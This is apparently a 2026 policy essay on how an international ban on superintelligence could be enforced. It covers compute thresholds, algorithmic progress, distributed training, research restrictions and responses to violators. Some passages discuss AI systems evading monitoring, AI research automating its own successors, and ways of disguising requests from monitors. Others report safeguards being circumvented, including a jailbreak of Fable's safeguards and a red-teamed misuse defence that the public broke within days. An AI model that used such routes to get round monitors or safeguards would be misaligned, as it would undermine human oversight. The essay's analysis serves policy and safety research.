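A newer estimate puts *g* at about 6. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which are standard tests of tasks such as mathematics and programming. Most benchmarks are useful for only a few years, because early models fail every question and later ones answer nearly all of them. The researchers therefore placed all the models and benchmarks on one scale, using the formula

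expected score = σ(*α*(*C* − *D*))

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, *α* is how sharply scores rise on that benchmark, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 100%. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. Placing weak and strong models on the same scale let the researchers estimate how quickly the compute needed for a given capability was falling.

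The older estimate covers only text prediction, which models learn in the first stage of training, called pretraining. The newer one covers finished models, so it also reflects gains from later stages such as reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for solving problems. A ban is meant to limit what finished models can do, so the sixfold estimate is probably the better guide, although it reduces many abilities to a single number.

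### What happens to the limits

The table applies both rates to MIRI's two main limits. The last two columns show how far the hardware limit would have to fall to give the same protection as 16 H100-equivalents do at the start.

| Years after the start | 10^24 FLOP matches (threefold) | 10^24 FLOP matches (sixfold) | Equivalent chip limit (threefold) | Equivalent chip limit (sixfold) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
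| 0 | 10^24 | 10^24 | 16 | 16 |
| 1 | 3 × 10^24 | 6 × 10^24 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 9 × 10^24 | 3.6 × 10^25 | 1.8 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10^25 | 2.2 × 10^26 | 0.6 | 0.07 |
| 5 | 2.4 × 10^26 | 7.8 × 10^27 | 0.07 | 0.002 |

The chip limit would have to fall below a single H100 after about 2.5 years at the threefold rate, or 1.5 years at the sixfold rate. Scher and colleagues accept this, and write that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous if progress continued. They doubt that anyone could monitor them all, and they think it would be wrong to try.

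MIRI published its limits in late 2025, so the one-year row roughly describes the end of 2026. At the threefold rate, a permitted run would now produce a model nearly as capable as one that took 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train in 2025, which is the estimated size of DeepSeek-R1's training run. At the sixfold rate, it would produce a more capable model than that.

Chips also get cheaper. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the computing power a dollar buys grows 1.3-fold a year. Combined with threefold algorithmic progress, this would cut the cost of the chips needed for a given result by a factor of 3.9 each year. A project that needs $500,000 worth of chips today would need about $8,400 worth after three years. With sixfold algorithmic progress, it would need about $1,050 worth.

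Algorithms can also improve in sudden jumps that average rates don't show. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the model design behind today's chatbots, by itself cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. Another such discovery could make a limit obsolete with little warning. So could an alternative to today's neural networks, if it needed far less compute from the start.

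Governments could lower the limits as algorithms improved. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends that regulators update their thresholds and combine them with other measures. But governments would also face pressure to raise the limits. Epoch AI projects that a fixed threshold will cover more and more models as training runs grow, so regulators will have to supervise many models or raise the threshold. Under a ban, officials would have to lower it, and each reduction would affect more companies and universities.

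### New evidence from 2026

Developers now need less compute for frontier models than many outsiders thought. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that Anthropic used less than 10^26 FLOP to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said people often overestimate the compute used to train the company's models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, credits rapid algorithmic progress, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

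This is a serious problem for plans that would forbid only runs above 10^27 FLOP, such as Aguirre's, because most of the year's Claude models used a tenth of that or less. A company that trained only such models would also fall outside California's SB 53, which starts at 10^26 FLOP. MIRI's limit is lower, at 10^24 FLOP, which is as little as a hundredth of what these runs used. But a run of that size could match one of 10^26 FLOP after about 4.2 years if algorithms become three times as efficient each year, or 2.6 years if they become six times as efficient.

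In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) examined the results for 13 models on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, roughly seven times faster. METR's range for the acceleration is four to ten times, according to Radar Digital. General measures of capability did not speed up nearly as much.

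A faster fall in loss does not prove that algorithms are improving seven times faster. The pseudonymous forum writer gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. An executive had described the model released around March as two years of research coming together at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its problems, applied a backlog of ordinary human research, and then used much more compute. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord worries the shape of the curve is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI used a small sample.

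gw's explanation is plausible, but it would not comfort the designers of a ban. If a company can fall behind on pretraining for two years and then catch up in months, an annual review of the threshold could come too late.

### Limiting loss instead of compute

Pachocki proposed that companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and not cross a limit until they had become better at understanding and monitoring AI. A loss limit would not need to be adjusted as algorithms improve, because a more efficient method would reach the same limit with less compute.

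The main defect of using loss as the measure is that it leaves out everything a model learns after pretraining. Mowshowitz observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differed little in loss, although GPT-5.2 was released almost three years later and was far more capable. Kaplan gives similar examples from Anthropic, whose Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet models had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's internal capability index. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 also had similar losses but scored 127 and 149.

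Kaplan warns that a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems, and would give them time to find better training methods. A limit on FLOP is better in this respect if it counts every stage of training. Inspectors can also check a FLOP limit without seeing the model. They would need access to the model to measure its loss, and companies currently measure loss on different data.

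Anthropic would instead combine tests of the finished model's abilities, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and measurements of how much AI helps build its successors. This would capture more of the danger but bring back the uncertainty of a ban defined by outcomes.

### Why compute still matters

A limit on compute could slow AI progress considerably without stopping it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that the compute used for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. With threefold annual algorithmic progress, the combined growth is 15-fold a year. A fixed limit would leave only the algorithmic progress, which over three years would mean a 27-fold improvement instead of a 3,375-fold one. The slowdown may be smaller if frontier developers now rely less on larger runs, as Anthropic's disclosure suggests.

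Algorithmic progress would probably slow under a ban too, because researchers have to test many ideas at large scale. Industry practitioners report that ideas often work in small experiments and then fail in bigger ones. Other ideas help little in small experiments but much more in large ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example of a design that improves efficiency by only 10% in a run of 10^20 FLOP but fourfold in one of 10^25. If a ban kept training runs from growing to the larger size, developers would not get the fourfold gain.

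Experiments with small models support the same conclusion. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han trained models with the published methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025, using up to 10^19 FLOP per run. Better data made training 12 times more efficient and better models 3.7 times, for a combined gain of 44 times in six years. That is about 1.9 times a year, well below both of the other estimates. The experiments covered only pretraining and fairly easy tests. Patel and Han think research on model design was valuable mainly because it made much larger runs possible, which a ban would forbid anyway.

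Tom Davidson thinks scale has little effect on estimates of progress, because companies probably measure their progress every few months and their training runs grow little in that time. But a ban like MIRI's would cut the largest runs by a factor of up to 100, so many methods developed for large models would lose some of their value. So the rates of three and six are more likely to overstate progress under a strict ban than to understate it, at least while people do most of the research. At 1.9-fold a year, the equivalent chip limit would take 4.3 years to fall from 16 chips to one.

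Companies need compute for experiments as well as for the final training run. Earlier studies disagree about how much a shortage of compute would hold researchers back, and the answer is not publicly known.

### Training spread over many sites

A developer could also evade a limit on chips by dividing a training run among small sites. In ordinary training, the chips exchange corrections after every batch of data, which requires very fast connections. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind published DiLoCo, a method in which each site trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of batches before the sites combine their changes. In their experiments, eight groups of chips matched the results of ordinary training while communicating 500 times less.

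For a model with 100 billion weights, the corrections take up 200 gigabytes. Sending them takes about 27 minutes over a connection of one gigabit per second, which many homes have. If each batch takes ten seconds, this is far too slow for ordinary training, which exchanges corrections after every batch. But if the sites exchange corrections only once every 500 batches, they have 83 minutes between exchanges, which is more than enough time.

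The company Prime Intellect showed in 2024 that training across distant machines works outside the laboratory when it trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, on a trillion tokens, using up to 14 machines on three continents. Each machine had eight H100s, half the number that MIRI's draft would allow outside a monitored site. The run took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, so it would have required approval under the draft, but nobody could have discovered it by looking for large groups of chips.

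Four sites with 16 H100s each could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in a year, and 48 sites could do it in a month. The run would be illegal even though every site complied with the hardware rule. In practice, the chips at each site must have enough memory for the whole model, coordination wastes some compute, and each additional participant makes a leak more likely. Inspectors could also look for one owner behind many purchases. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests that a treaty might forbid research on decentralised training because it threatens verification. That could prevent further improvements, but existing methods are already public.

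### Using more compute when the model runs

Training limits also do not cover what a developer can achieve with a finished model. Since OpenAI released its first reasoning models in 2024, developers have improved answers by letting models work on a problem for longer. They can also run a model many times and keep the best result. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, and a program can recognise a correct solution. After *n* attempts, the chance of at least one success is

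1 − 0.9^*n*

With 22 attempts, it is about 90%. Making many attempts works well for mathematics and programming, where software can check the answer, but much less well for questions whose good answers are hard to tell from bad ones.

Developers can train the next model on the best answers from the current one, so compute spent on running a model partly replaces compute spent on training. Inspectors would have to decide whether to count the compute used for running models towards the limit. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that reasoning models are an early sign that their plan depends too heavily on large training runs. They think the plan would probably suffice if governments adopted it soon. But once someone has trained a model that is dangerous to run, governments would also have to control the use of AI, which the plan mostly tries to avoid.

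### Restrictions on research

To address this, MIRI proposes restricting the research itself. In June 2026, Aaron Scher of MIRI examined how governments could check compliance with such restrictions, without settling which research to restrict. He listed 28 measures in four groups.

| Target | Measures | Examples | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, interviews, search warrants, sting operations | Someone has to know about the project or find traces of it |
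| Declared AI organisations | 12 | Automated review of code, resident auditors, advance approval of research plans | They miss work done elsewhere |
| Declared chips | 5 | Review of training methods, monitoring of the tasks given to models | They miss hidden chips |
| Spread of dangerous tools and knowledge | 3 | Better security for model weights, algorithms and data | Nobody can recall what has already leaked |

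Five of the 28 are not strictly checks. One is for national leaders to declare publicly that secret AI research is a serious offence, even if a superior orders it. Governments could begin interviews and whistleblower programmes quickly, while most checks on chips need more engineering. Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the best way to find secret projects. For known companies he prefers automated review, in which an AI system reads all the code and alerts inspectors only to possible violations. Inspectors would then have to make sure that the system was given all the code and that nobody had tricked it.

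The number of people involved is small enough for this to be conceivable. Estimates range from thousands, counting only technical staff at frontier companies, to tens of millions, counting every software engineer. Scher considers tens of thousands a reasonable overall figure.

A bigger problem is that much of the research that improves algorithms needs little equipment. Scher cites a 2025 study by his colleague Peter Barnett of the innovations behind two large language models, Meta's Llama 3 and China's DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed around half of them with fewer than 8 H100-equivalents, or about 10^21 FLOP in total, which eight H100s at half speed can perform in three days. Both numbers are below MIRI's limits for unmonitored work, so a compute limit alone would not have restricted about half of these innovations.

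A violator who discovered a better method on a few chips would still need many more to train a powerful model with it. Most large groups of chips would be monitored, so Scher proposes that inspectors review the code for training runs there and reject any unfamiliar method that could advance frontier AI. This is one of his most useful ideas because it would keep the results of secret research off the largest machines. A government could still use those results in a hidden data centre. If secret research continued to improve efficiency threefold a year, a hidden site with 1,000 H100-equivalents could do after three years what would take 27,000 today.

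Legal penalties would probably deter far more research than inspectors would detect. Investors would withdraw, journals would reject papers, and most scientists would find other work. Scher guesses that effort on frontier AI research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. If progress slowed in proportion, then with a tenth of the effort, the equivalent chip limit would take 25 years to fall below one H100 instead of 2.5, or 15 years instead of 1.5 at the sixfold rate. The real slowdown could be smaller, since the most determined researchers would be the most likely to continue, and they could start with the most promising ideas. Still, by this estimate, research restrictions could do more to preserve a compute limit than any adjustment to the limit itself.

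Officials would first have to define the forbidden research. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) want a definition that reasonable experts would apply in the same way and that companies could not escape by relabelling their work. They would rather include some harmless work than miss work that speeds up AI. They also treat activities that use little compute as negligible. That may be sensible when the aim is to slow large companies, but Barnett's results suggest that ignoring such activities would be a mistake in a ban.

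The definition would also have to cover data. In Patel and Han's experiments, better data contributed about three times as much as better models, and much of the improvement came from choosing and cleaning web pages. Scher expects such violations to be hard to detect, because companies also filter data for legitimate reasons.

### When AI systems do the research

Many of these checks rely on people, who could report a violation, fail an interview or attract attention by changing jobs. AI systems do none of these things unless their developers design them to. Scher concludes that a secret project needs both compute and experts today, but will need only compute once AI can do most AI research. If each participant has a 0.5% chance of leaking the project in a year, cutting the staff from 50 people to five reduces the yearly chance of a leak from 22% to 2.5%.

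A few chips could run many copies of an AI model. A model needs about two operations per weight for each token it generates, so one that uses 100 billion weights needs 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token. An H100 working at a tenth of its full speed could generate about 500 tokens a second. The 16 chips that MIRI would leave unmonitored could therefore run 160 copies at once, each generating 50 tokens a second. This would leave little compute for experiments, but the copies could plan research and write code around the clock.

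This is already partly a problem. Anthropic acknowledges in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that AI systems have begun to automate more of the work of building their successors. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, and thought AI assistance was the most likely source of most of the speed-up. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and suggests that Anthropic may have had the same gain from reinforcement learning a year later. Most of METR's evidence is redacted, so outsiders cannot easily tell which explanation is right.

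The worst case for a compute limit would be a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve their own algorithms faster and faster on the same chips. Davidson describes a common way to judge whether this is possible:

*r* = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency ÷ growth rate of research effort

If *r* is above one, each round of improvements adds more than enough research effort to offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, and progress accelerates. If it is below one, progress fades. Past estimates of *r* may be too high because researchers had ever more compute for their experiments and final runs, which they would not have under a limit. *My picture of the present in AI*, written by mid-2026, put the speed-up at 1.6-fold for engineering but only 1.15 to 1.2-fold for overall AI progress, partly because experiments need compute. A ban that kept large experiments off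 monitored chips would tighten this constraint, though nobody knows whether it would be enough.

Inspectors could monitor AI systems that do research more closely than human researchers, because reading everything a model writes raises fewer legal and moral objections than reading a scientist's messages. Scher suggests that software on monitored chips could check requests and answers for forbidden research, or that chips could run only approved models. Neither method works on hidden chips, however. Users could also disguise their requests, and earlier attempts to make computers run only approved content have a poor record.

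He would also prevent companies from building AI systems that are capable researchers, for example by limiting computer code to 5% of a model's training data. That advice has become harder to follow. MIRI's draft aims to stop development before AI can automate AI research, and it lets people keep using existing models. The more of that research existing models can do, the more closely a treaty would have to control their use, including the use of any copies that thieves or foreign governments had already taken.

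### Freedom, surveillance and lost benefits

Better algorithms make dangerous AI easier to build, but they also reduce the cost and energy use of translation, medical software and other permitted tools. A broad research ban would give up some of these gains. Scher and colleagues want explicit exceptions for safe, specialised AI and expect little harm to other sciences, but they admit that the restrictions might have to be fairly broad within AI. A method that makes a medical model cheaper to train may do the same for a general one, and reviewers often cannot predict how people will use a discovery.

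Restrictions on publishing would also conflict with scientific freedom, though they have American precedents. The Atomic Energy Act treats information about nuclear weapon design as classified from the moment someone produces it, and a 1951 law lets the government keep certain patents secret. But those rules affect far fewer people than a ban on a central part of computer science would. An American appeals court ruled in 2000 that the constitutional protection of speech covers computer source code, which would give researchers a basis for challenging a ban.

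Scher and colleagues agree that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but argue that capability grows through both compute and algorithms, so a treaty that stopped only one would not prevent superintelligence. This argument is convincing for a ban meant to last decades, but less so for a pause of a year or two, because a strict compute limit would keep much of its value over that time.

The surveillance could be severe. Scher's list includes software that records what researchers do on their work computers, secure offices without personal phones, and lie detector tests, which scientists have not shown to be reliable. He warns that governments could misuse some of these measures for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. MIRI's draft would counter this with narrow legal powers, transparency and control by several countries. Those safeguards would be weakest in countries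 where courts and journalists cannot challenge the government, including China, whose participation the treaty needs.

MIRI's best defense of monitoring specialists is that the alternative could be more intrusive. If algorithms kept improving at recent rates, inspectors would eventually have to monitor ordinary computers to enforce the same limit on AI capabilities. Monitoring tens of thousands of specialists would affect far fewer people than monitoring everyone who owns a powerful computer, but it would burden those specialists heavily, and some of them would be working to make AI safe.

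## What would happen if a country broke the ban or refused to join?

Catching a violator deters others only if someone can stop the violator before it finishes building the banned AI. A government that expects to have superintelligence in three weeks has little reason to fear sanctions that would take three years to hurt its economy, even if it is certain that satellites will spot the project.

### Breakout time

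Breakout time is the time a violator needs to get from an open or detected breach to the forbidden result. A response can prevent that result only if

time to agree on a response + time for it to take effect < breakout time

A training run above 10^24 FLOP would break MIRI's draft treaty but would probably not produce superintelligence. Nobody knows how much computing superintelligence would take. If it took 10^27 FLOP, the chips that Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025, equivalent to about 1.1 million H100s, could do it in three weeks at half speed. The five American companies that own most of the world's AI chips could do it in under two days. The real times would be longer, because the chips are spread across many data centres and developers need time for preparation and failed attempts. But a year in which algorithms became three times as efficient would cut these times to a third.

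Breakout time also depends on what happens to existing chips under the ban. Scher and colleagues estimate that a country would need a decade or more to start again if governments had dismantled both the chips and the supply chain. The other delays in the table are rough guesses.

| Existing chips | What a violator must do first | Delay before training |
|---|---|---|
| Running under inspection | Expel the inspectors and load new software | Hours or days |
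| Switched off and sealed | Break the seals, restore power and replace failed parts | Days or weeks |
| Destroyed, but factories still working | Divert new chips and install them | Months or longer |
| Destroyed, and factories dismantled | Rebuild the supply chain | A decade or more |

Switching chips off makes cheating easier to see but does little to delay a government that controls the building they are in. Destroying chips and factories provides most of the extra time, but it is also by far the most expensive option.

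MIRI's draft leaves chips running wherever inspectors can verify their use. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the concern that this makes breakout too quick, but they think strong inspections and a real willingness to enforce the treaty would be enough. The draft also tries to lengthen breakout time without shutting those chips down. Its executive council could cap annual chip production, and a member could buy chipmaking equipment only if the whole council agreed. Members would also gather their chips at declared sites, which other countries could disable more easily.

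The draft's dispute procedure is fast by diplomatic standards. An accused country has 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to answer it, compared with ten days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. If the council then calls for a challenge inspection, the country has 24 hours to open the site. In those six days, a data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents could perform 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP. The procedure is too slow to prevent a small breach of the limit but might be fast enough to interrupt a project that needed several months.

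### The available responses

| Response | Would a government do it? | Risk of escalation | If the accusation is wrong | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prosecution | Probably, against its own companies | Very low | A court can acquit | Prosecutors and courts |
| Cutting off chips | Less likely if its own trade suffers | Moderate | Sales can resume | Supplier countries |
| Sanctions | Often, but slowly | Moderate | Governments can lift them | Each government, or the UN Security Council |
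| Sabotage | Yes, some already have | High | Equipment is lost | One government, in secret |
| Military force | Rarely against a nuclear power | Very high | People are dead | One government or a coalition |

### Punishing companies at home

Under the bill that Sanders and Casar proposed, a person who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, similar to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A company would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk explains as forcing the company to dissolve, cancelling its charter and permanently ending its business. The penalties also cover attempts, so prosecutors could act before a superintelligence was built.

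These threats would deter companies far more than the $1 million fines in California's and New York's transparency laws. Few engineers would risk 20 years in prison for an employer, and few investors would fund a company that the government could dissolve. But a trial can take years, so during a breakout officials would need the power to shut down a data centre immediately and defend the decision in court afterwards. They would also have to secure the dissolved company's chips and model weights, which its creditors would want to sell.

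The US government acted quickly to restrict access to AI models in June 2026. On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using its two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone within hours, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026). It was the first time the government had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. Ten days earlier, Trump had signed an order for a voluntary system of vetting models before release (ABC News, *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline*, 2026).

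David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could help someone operate a cyberweapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique had revealed only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. It also said that the letter gave no details of the security concern.

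The legal basis was also doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "novel and uncertain", because the rule on foreign nationals inside the United States covers the release of technology, and someone who asks a model a question never receives its weights or code. The department had also cited a rule about military intelligence users in certain countries, yet it restricted foreigners from every country. The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June. The department lifted the controls a week later, after a review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Users began to regain access on 1 July (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*).

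The episode is good evidence that the US government can take an American product off the market in an afternoon, without a new law or a court hearing. It is weaker evidence that the government could enforce a ban on development, because the order restricted who could use two finished models and Anthropic kept the weights. Anthropic also complied despite its objections, and a company that thought it was weeks from superintelligence might not.

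The withdrawal is not evidence about rivals. The Commerce Department cannot recall a model from a Chinese company's servers. The Chinese government could presumably give its companies similar orders, but a foreign government would want to know whether it had done so and whether it had exempted its military. Prosecutors are unlikely to stop a secret project run by their own government.

If Commerce was wrong about the danger, the mistake cost Anthropic 18 days of business from two products. Critics worry more about how officials reached the decision. Rozenshtein wants Congress to set standards and a defined process, partly because the Pentagon had already blacklisted Anthropic and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated the order. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the vetting system is now voluntary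 in name only. The administration reportedly finished its framework in August but had not published it by October, when Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know which models it covered. Secret rules may be enough to control a domestic company, but they would do little to convince China that the United States was enforcing its side of a ban.

### Cutting off chips and trade

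Under MIRI's draft, members would normally approve chip sales to each other and refuse them to countries that stay outside, which would give hesitant governments a reason to join. If that failed, members could stop outsiders from renting chips or using AI models over the internet. Beyond that, the draft lists trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council.

Cutting off the supply of advanced chips is a strong threat against a country with no AI industry, because a few companies can halt that supply. The threat is much weaker against a country that already has a million chips, because they last for several years and a violator would need them for only a few weeks or months. Sanctions take even longer to work, and the United States, China and Russia can each veto them in the Security Council. North Korea endured UN sanctions after its 2006 nuclear test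 and kept building weapons.

Trade pressure may be more useful for getting an agreement in the first place. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), Peter Salib, a law professor writing with the philosopher Simon Goldstein, argues that China will not accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. He therefore wants the United States to be ready to threaten "throttling" to bring China into a deal that slows both countries. A threat made before an agreement does not have to work within a breakout time of weeks, because it is meant to change what China expects from a long race.

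But China has to believe the threat, and recent American policy gives it reasons not to. *A Strategy of Extraction* (Bauerle Danzman, 2026) recounts that in August 2025 the Trump administration let Nvidia and its competitor AMD resume selling advanced AI chips to China in return for 15% of the revenue, after Trump first asked for 20%. The National Interest's *Washington's Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China's Growing Strength* (2025) argues that fear of disrupted trade was already reshaping American controls. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026) still describes a choice between making deals with China and enforcing the controls firmly, and expects something in between.

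Restricting chip sales to China would put less pressure on it as Huawei makes more of its own chips. Restricting trade more broadly would hurt China more, but China could retaliate against American companies and consumers. If Chinese leaders concluded that the United States wanted to keep them behind even if they signed an agreement, the threat of restrictions would give them another reason to race. To have a chance of working, the threat would have to come with a believable promise to lift the restrictions once China agreed, and with terms that did not keep China permanently in second place.

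### Sabotage

Sabotage can work faster than sanctions and with less bloodshed than bombing. MIRI's draft allows cyberattacks on AI projects as one of several "Protective Actions", and cites Stuxnet, the computer worm that destroyed many of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010. Stuxnet, reportedly built by the United States and Israel, set Iran's nuclear programme back but did not end it.

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the sabotage proposal that MIRI and others criticise as hard to monitor, comes from the 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy*. Its authors are Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They expected rivals to start with covert cyberattacks and go as far as physical attacks on data centres.

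MAIM's great advantage over a treaty is that no country has to sign anything. The threat of sabotage is also fairly believable, because a state that feared permanent domination would have a strong motive to carry it out. However, each government would decide for itself when a rival had gone too far, without a treaty's numerical limit or inspectors to check its suspicions first. MIRI's draft also threatens sabotage, both against members that cheat and against countries that never signed.

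Covert attacks might also lead a government that expects sabotage to blame a rival for an ordinary failure, since large training runs often fail because of faulty chips or software errors. Malware can also spread to hospitals or power grids. Hendrycks and colleagues would reduce these risks by having states explain the steps of escalation in advance and build large data centres far from cities. Scher and colleagues do not require data centres to be far from cities, because they think governments could probably shut them down without much harm to people nearby.

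### Military force

MIRI's draft treaty lets a member seize or destroy another country's AI chips, whether or not that country has signed. The action must be necessary and proportionate, and normally comes only after milder measures have failed. As soon as security allows, the attacker must publicly name its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. It may not annex territory or try to change the regime. Other members promise not to treat a justified attack as aggression. Most treaties would leave this permission implicit, but Scher and colleagues spell it out because they think a clear threat deters better and is harder to abuse.

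MIRI's president, Nate Soares, and its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, argued for a ban in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its online supplement, *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, considers leaders who do not accept that superintelligence would kill them too. It argues that such a leader could still see that the great powers regarded a superintelligence project as a threat to their own lives, and would probably not challenge them. If the leader went ahead anyway, it argues, saving humanity would justify limited strikes, or even a war if the other side escalated.

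This argument is hard to fault if superintelligence really would kill everyone, but if the great powers all believed that, they would hardly need to threaten each other. Threats would matter most when they disagreed, and the argument is weakest there because a government would have to risk war over a danger that its opponent, and perhaps many of its own citizens, thought imaginary.

The precedents all involve much weaker opponents. The United States bombed Iraq in 1998 after it obstructed weapons inspectors, and in June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. A year later, Israel was bombing Iran again. Neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons, and no country has bombed the territory of a major nuclear power to stop a weapons programme. If the United States bombed a Chinese data centre, China would have to decide within minutes whether the missiles were aimed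 only at computers. China's earlier promise not to retaliate would give little assurance if it had already decided to break the treaty.

The legal argument is also contested. MIRI's draft relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article refers to a state that has suffered an armed attack. Many international lawyers accept force against an imminent attack, but far fewer would accept it against a training run. A country that refused to join could also argue that it never agreed to the limit.

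### Who decides that a country has cheated?

Under MIRI's draft, the executive council rules on violations and can order more monitoring, demand that a country give up chips, call for sanctions or recommend Protective Actions. The whole council must agree to a challenge inspection, so either the United States or China could block one on its own territory. The other country would then have to judge the evidence alone. The draft allows a member with "credible evidence" to attack first, and the council reviews the attack afterwards.

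Credible evidence can easily be wrong. Suppose a government thinks there is a 5% chance that its rival has a secret project. It then receives intelligence of a kind that would turn up in 90% of real cases and 5% of innocent ones. The chance of a violation rises to

(0.05 × 0.90) ÷ (0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.05) ≈ 49%

A government that attacked on this evidence would be wrong about half the time. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 largely because it believed Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, although UN inspectors in the country had not found any. American investigators later concluded that Iraq had no stockpiles of these weapons when it was invaded.

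Governments should first respond to a suspected violation with steps they can reverse. The suspected country could switch off the disputed data centre while inspectors investigated, losing a few days of computing. Scher and colleagues also mention mutual kill switches, which would let American and Chinese officials permanently shut down each other's chips, and hardware locks, which would disable chips unless several countries regularly renewed their approval. The locks seem better because officials could correct a false alarm by renewing approval. Either device, if it worked, could stop a violator within minutes, though it would not affect hidden chips. A hostile state might also disable the device in advance or use it to blackmail a country that was complying.

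### Leaving lawfully and lifting the ban

A country might also leave openly. MIRI's draft lets a member withdraw with 12 months' notice if extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. During that year, it would have to destroy its large groups of chips and its advanced chipmaking equipment, or move them to places the council controls. After leaving, it could still face Protective Actions if it tried to build superintelligence. Some governments might refuse to sign because withdrawing would not free them to do what the treaty forbids.

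In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), Lennart Finke gives more weight to national sovereignty and proposes only four months' notice for withdrawal. Finke assumes that most leading AI states have signed but that an outsider might catch up by building a large data centre. The fastest such build so far took about four months, so a member that gave notice when construction began could resume training in time to stay ahead. But the same clause would help a member that wanted to race. If it kept 1.1 million H100-equivalents running, it could finish a run of 10^27 FLOP three weeks after the notice expired. Finke would omit the clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI.

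Earlier treaties offer little guidance on when to lift a ban. Finke examined agreements on nuclear weapons, biological weapons, warships and the environment, and found that none set conditions for ending the whole agreement once it had achieved its purpose. They mostly provide for dissatisfied members to leave. The United States used such a clause to quit the treaty on missile defences in 2002, and North Korea used one to leave the NPT, though many countries still do not recognise its withdrawal.

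A good condition for ending the ban would measure whether advanced AI had become safe, and every member would be able to see when it was met. These aims conflict. A fixed date is clear but unrelated to safety. Expert agreement that the main problems are solved would be more informative, but governments might reject the experts' judgement. Counting harmful incidents is simple, but few incidents while AI is restricted would be weak evidence that unrestricted AI is safe, and someone who wanted to keep the ban could cause incidents on purpose.

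A system can also pass early safety tests and fail later ones. Finke describes a defence against misuse that researchers led by Andy Zou tested for a total of 3,000 hours. In that time, no single person could make the system produce harmful output in all ten test cases. When the researchers opened the test to the public, several people managed it within five days.

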